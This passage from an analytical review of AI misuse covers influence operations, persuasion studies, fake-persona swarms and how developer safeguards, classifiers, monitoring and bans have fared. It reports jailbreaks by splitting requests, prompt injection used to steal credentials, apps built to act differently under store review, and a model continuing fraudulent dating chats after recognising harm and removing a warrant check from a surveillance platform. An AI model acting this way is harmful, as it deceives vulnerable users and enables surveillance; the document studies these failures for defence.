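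The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to make some forgeries, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

The high rating seems to be based on a hoax in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives said they posed as a regional education authority and asked schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, a Polish site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European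 Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

AI contributed little to this chain of events. The trick needed a fake email address and a good sense of which historical grievance would provoke a reaction. The politician who reacted was on a different continent from the campaign's main audience, and may well have already held the same view of Bandera. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI could not rely on their reports and had to look for evidence in the press.

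Bogus Bylines is the better example for Chapter 8. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under seven invented names. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for these operators, because a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce English that legitimate outlets would publish. The better writing got the articles past editors and so to the outlets' readers. However, one of the invented authors posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

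The same Iranians also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives separate ratings of Category Four for the articles and Category Two for the comments. The group got very different results depending on whose channel it used.

| Operation | Main channel | Breakout category |
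|---|---|---|
| GTG-54002 | About 70 new websites and fake X accounts | Two |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media accounts | Two |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | About a dozen existing outlets | Four |
| GTG-04001 | An existing radio station | Four |
| Dark Clark | A front research centre, and hoaxes that the press reported | Five |

Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help propagandists write more and translate better, but did not solve their main challenge, which was distribution. OpenAI later found an example in a Russian content farm, where some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The posts were not randomly assigned to accounts, so their wording may have mattered too, but wording alone is unlikely to explain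 such a large gap.

### Persuading someone who is already listening

Chapter 8 also suggested that personalised content might be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one or more of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much participants' views changed, compared with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

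The models persuaded people, and a conversation was roughly 40 to 50% more effective than a short written message. Personalisation added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a better strategy raised it by up to 27%. The most successful approach was to fill the conversation with facts and claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

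This differs from the phishing results, where tailored emails did far better than generic ones, but the tasks are also different. A phishing email only has to seem relevant for the few seconds before someone clicks, and mentioning the reader's own work does that well. Changing a political opinion takes reasons, and much the same reasons seem to work on most people. The evidence therefore supports Chapter 8's claim about personal content much better for fraud than for politics.

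Hackenburg and colleagues also had tens of thousands of people who had agreed to have a conversation, an audience GTG-54002 never managed to get. Their experiments measure what happens once a conversation has begun, while the Breakout Scale measures whether a message reaches anyone. A campaign has to reach people and then influence them. The operators of Date Bait found their audience through advertisements, and a political campaign could try the same. Whoever controlled an assistant that millions of people already consult would have the least trouble finding an audience, a case that Chapter 8 left to future research.

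### Fake crowds

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) think AI may soon overcome the distribution problem by itself. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, also in *Science*, describes groups of AI-run personas that keep a stable identity and memory, join real communities, coordinate with each other and adjust to the replies they get. Such a persona could build an audience over months of ordinary conversation. A thousand of them could then make it seem that everybody agrees. People often judge what is normal or acceptable by what others around them seem to think, so a false majority might influence someone whom no single argument would persuade.

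The article is a forecast based on abilities that models already have, and several parts of what it describes are already in use. Anthropic banned an account behind a commercial platform that targeted voters in Malaysia, constituency by constituency, with about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software made each account behave like a real person's for a while before using it in the campaign. In another case, operators cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran, who already trusted his name. OpenAI describes a much larger Chinese effort to silence critics at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

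These cases are not yet swarms of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe. The Malaysian platform reached only Category Two and mainly produced artificial popularity. One request was for a million fake views on the prime minister's account. The Chinese effort still needed its hundreds of staff, which suggests that the personas could not operate without human help.

But investigators can only rate the campaigns they find, and they often find them through careless mistakes, such as publishing identical articles or creating many accounts in the same week. Personas that behaved as Schroeder and colleagues predict would make fewer of these mistakes. The Chinese operators also ran AI models on their own computers, and OpenAI learned of the wider effort largely because one operator asked ChatGPT to edit the status reports.

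## How well the safeguards have worked

A criminal who wants an assistant's help faces several defences in turn. The developer decides who may use the model, the model may refuse, and a separate classifier may block the exchange. Investigators may notice the activity later and close the account. *Malicious Uses* (Rodriguez, Trask and colleagues, 2024), the Chapter 8 discussed above, recommended measures for each stage. Most of the evidence on how these defences perform comes from the companies that run them.

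### Choosing the customers

Chapter 8 asked developers to review each model before release and decide which restrictions its worst misuses would justify. In April 2026, Anthropic placed a severe restriction on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over AISI's small test network. It kept the model from the public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Nearly 50 partners took part at the start, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more.

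The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws has become the bottleneck.

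OpenAI relies more on checking identities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how models at three levels of access respond to the same requests. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw, the ordinary model declines and offers safer help, such as a check for vulnerable software. The version for vetted defenders writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a smaller group can use for authorised attacks, will also run it.

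OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. What vetted users gain is mainly permission.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

These levels exist because a security tester and a thief can send the same request. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working demonstration of a flaw, and ten of them plan to break into someone else's system. If the requests are identical, a filter that checks only the request can't stop those ten without also refusing the 990 people with legitimate work. To tell them apart, the developer needs other information, such as who is asking or who owns the target.

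Identity checks provide some of this information, but they disadvantage defenders who have trouble proving who they are, such as a volunteer who maintains free software and may have no employer to vouch for them. The checks can also fail. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 got fake accounts past the identity checks of exchanges and marketplaces, and hijacked sessions that real people had verified. OpenAI requires stronger login security from users of its most permissive models, which makes a vetted account harder to steal but does not stop its owner from misusing it.

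Governments tried strict control of hacking tools in 2013, when an amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, extended it to intrusion software. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), the controls hindered ordinary security research, including the sharing of vulnerabilities across borders. After a backlash from researchers and companies, the United States declined to implement the amendment as written, and the amendment was later narrowed. The paper also points out that requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions protects against accidents but not malice, because a criminal will approve the attack.

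### Refusals

Rodriguez and colleagues expected many kinds of misuse to become less likely as models became better aligned, and recommended red teaming to find the remaining weaknesses. One test of this is GTG-30006, an Iranian operator who used free Claude accounts to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the operator split up the work. The refusals show that training stops many direct requests, but they come from one operator, so they do not give a general refusal rate.

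The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps mentioned earlier, GTG-15001, ran more than 20 of them and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude stayed in character in virtually every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

One fraudulent app used Claude to chat with customers, told them that they were meeting real people, and charged them to keep talking. Each conversation looked like one with an ordinary companion chatbot, so a model that saw only the conversation could hardly have refused without also refusing honest role-play. But in a few sampled exchanges, some with users who were seriously ill or in distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and continued anyway, so more information about the app would not have fixed those failures.

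### Classifiers

A classifier gives the developer a second chance to stop a harmful exchange. Chapter 8 called for shared ways of evaluating such defences. The most useful published figures cover false refusals and computing needs as well as resistance to attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe a system that screens all traffic with a lightweight check and passes suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more computation. Over more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, the system resisted universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards across many forbidden questions. It refused about one in 2,000 real requests (0.05%) and used a fortieth of the computation of the team's baseline classifier. Anthropic's 2025 version had added 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to computation.

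These results are for questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Hacking is a harder case, because security professionals routinely need information that would also help an attacker. Fasano and colleagues tested simple ways of getting round hacking safeguards on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and on safeguarded Claude models. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, and none worked on the Claude models. The difference is large, but Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and tests of simple techniques are weak evidence of what a patient expert could do.

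Zhipu's own behaviour is better evidence. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers tried to collect answers from Claude Fable to train their own model in hacking. Fable's classifiers degraded the results, and the researchers eventually gave up. They then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

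Anthropic now blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, on its most capable models. Guru and colleagues explain that the company handles riskier requests with both defensive and offensive uses through a verification programme. Its investigation of biological research led it to conclude that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields.

These safeguards do not solve prompt injection. An assistant has to read outside material to be useful, and it has no fully reliable way to tell information from commands. A criminal known as GTG-50020 used this weakness to get an AI vendor's automated testing system to reveal its credentials, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques. The criminal also tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed. Developers can make injections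 less likely to succeed and limit what a deceived assistant can do, but they cannot yet prevent every successful injection.

### Monitoring and bans

Misuse found through monitoring has since justified Chapter 8's warning against relying too heavily on pre-release defences. After its November 2025 threat report, Anthropic identified new categories of misuse, including people using Claude to develop software for rockets and armed drones. It recently introduced classifiers to detect weapons development. It also learned that Claude had refused explicit profiling requests from two Iranian security units but had helped with much of the software they used for surveillance.

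Some of the best leads came from outside Anthropic. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own platform, which helped Anthropic find and remove an account producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. A tip from investigators at All Eyes On Wagner exposed the radio operation in the Central African Republic. This kind of sharing, recommended in Chapter 8 under responsible disclosure, led to the discovery of misuse that a single company might have missed.

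Dangerous accounts can look ordinary. In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, though it used only 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because of how its software linked the steps together, so a monitor that counted suspicious techniques would have ranked it too low. Anthropic is developing signals for this kind of activity. Privacy arrangements also restrict what a company can see. One reseller platform hid its customers' requests by using a service that retained no data.

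Investigators can ban an account once they find it, which is part of what Chapter 8 called rapid response. How much a ban achieves depends on timing. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The project was still a pilot, and the company found no evidence that the later stages had been used against real people.

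Anthropic banned the account too late to stop a surveillance platform that a single subscriber had built with Claude for Mali's state intelligence service. The subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude for most of the engineering. The platform, GTG-50027 in Anthropic's records, covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. One part of it writes intelligence dossiers on any phone number, and Claude removed a warrant requirement from that part at the subscriber's request. The ban ended Claude's help with design and programming, but the finished platform stayed in use because it ran on local models.

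A ban does more damage to an operation that needs the model every day, as the dating apps did, but the operator may still come back. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the reseller platform in May, the platform's operator regained access within days.

### Other ways to get a model

Attackers can avoid opening an account in their own name by using stolen keys, the credentials that let software use a paid AI service. The activist who attacked European political parties worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the ShinyHunters affiliates also used victims' keys. Attackers can also buy access from resellers, though some resellers are fraudulent. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to a different model under the name Claude and stole its customers' Anthropic credentials. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale, but a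 stolen key makes an attacker's requests look like those of a legitimate customer.

People can run open-weight models without going through a provider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the cyber scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in general ability at about four months, so hacking ability seems to spread to open models somewhat more slowly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a cyber gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

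Open-weight models may lag further behind frontier models in safeguards than in capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Even if Zhipu, the developer, had trained the model to refuse more often, users could modify their own copies.

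*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that progress in open-weight models undermines the case for restricted release. Uren is right that restricting one company's model cannot keep hacking ability out of criminals' hands for long. But a six-month delay is still worth having if defenders use it to repair software, and the 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Glasswing suggest that they could have used it well. It is still unclear how many of those repairs reached users in time.

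### Reports, evaluators and the law

Chapter 8 recommended that governments encourage companies to report misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed accounts that nobody else could write, but they choose which cases to include. A report that criticises Zhipu's safeguards or accuses rivals of copying Claude serves Anthropic's commercial interests. However, the same report is not purely promotional, since it also discloses that Claude helped a Chinese state security office over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

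Outside evaluators can check claims about what models can do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it was released, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. AISI's separate tests produced broadly similar results. Neither institute's tests measure how often criminals use the models or how many attempts at misuse a company's monitoring misses.

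New reporting laws will not fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The term covers four things:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights without permission, if this causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
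- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Ordinary misuse could fall only under the third, which requires a risk involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack or theft counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Influence operations are not on the list.

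New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state amended the act to follow California's definitions closely, so it does not cover ordinary crime either. Nothing made public about GTG-1002 would meet the reporting threshold, since people approved its break-ins and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The dating apps would not meet it either. Laws on data breaches may require a hacked company to notify its customers, but they generally do not require it to say whether the attacker used AI. To learn about most AI-assisted hacking, fraud and propaganda, the public will still depend on what AI companies choose to publish.

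### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whichever model the attacker uses. The most important one against hacking is to install security fixes quickly, but software makers sometimes publish a fix before users can get it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied this delay in Firefox. The AI model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The victim only had to load a web page. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can shorten this delay without an AI company's help by shipping fixes sooner after it publishes them.

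Fraud usually requires a payment, so banks have a chance to stop it even after a message has deceived the victim. Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to look for fraudsters' accounts. The rule does not cover cryptocurrency or transfers abroad, so it would do little against many international scams.

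Social networks and app stores can cut off a campaign's audience, which an AI company cannot do, so Anthropic passed details of the dating apps to Apple and Google. The apps were hard to review because the studio had designed them to behave differently during review and had varied their code so that the stores would not connect them.
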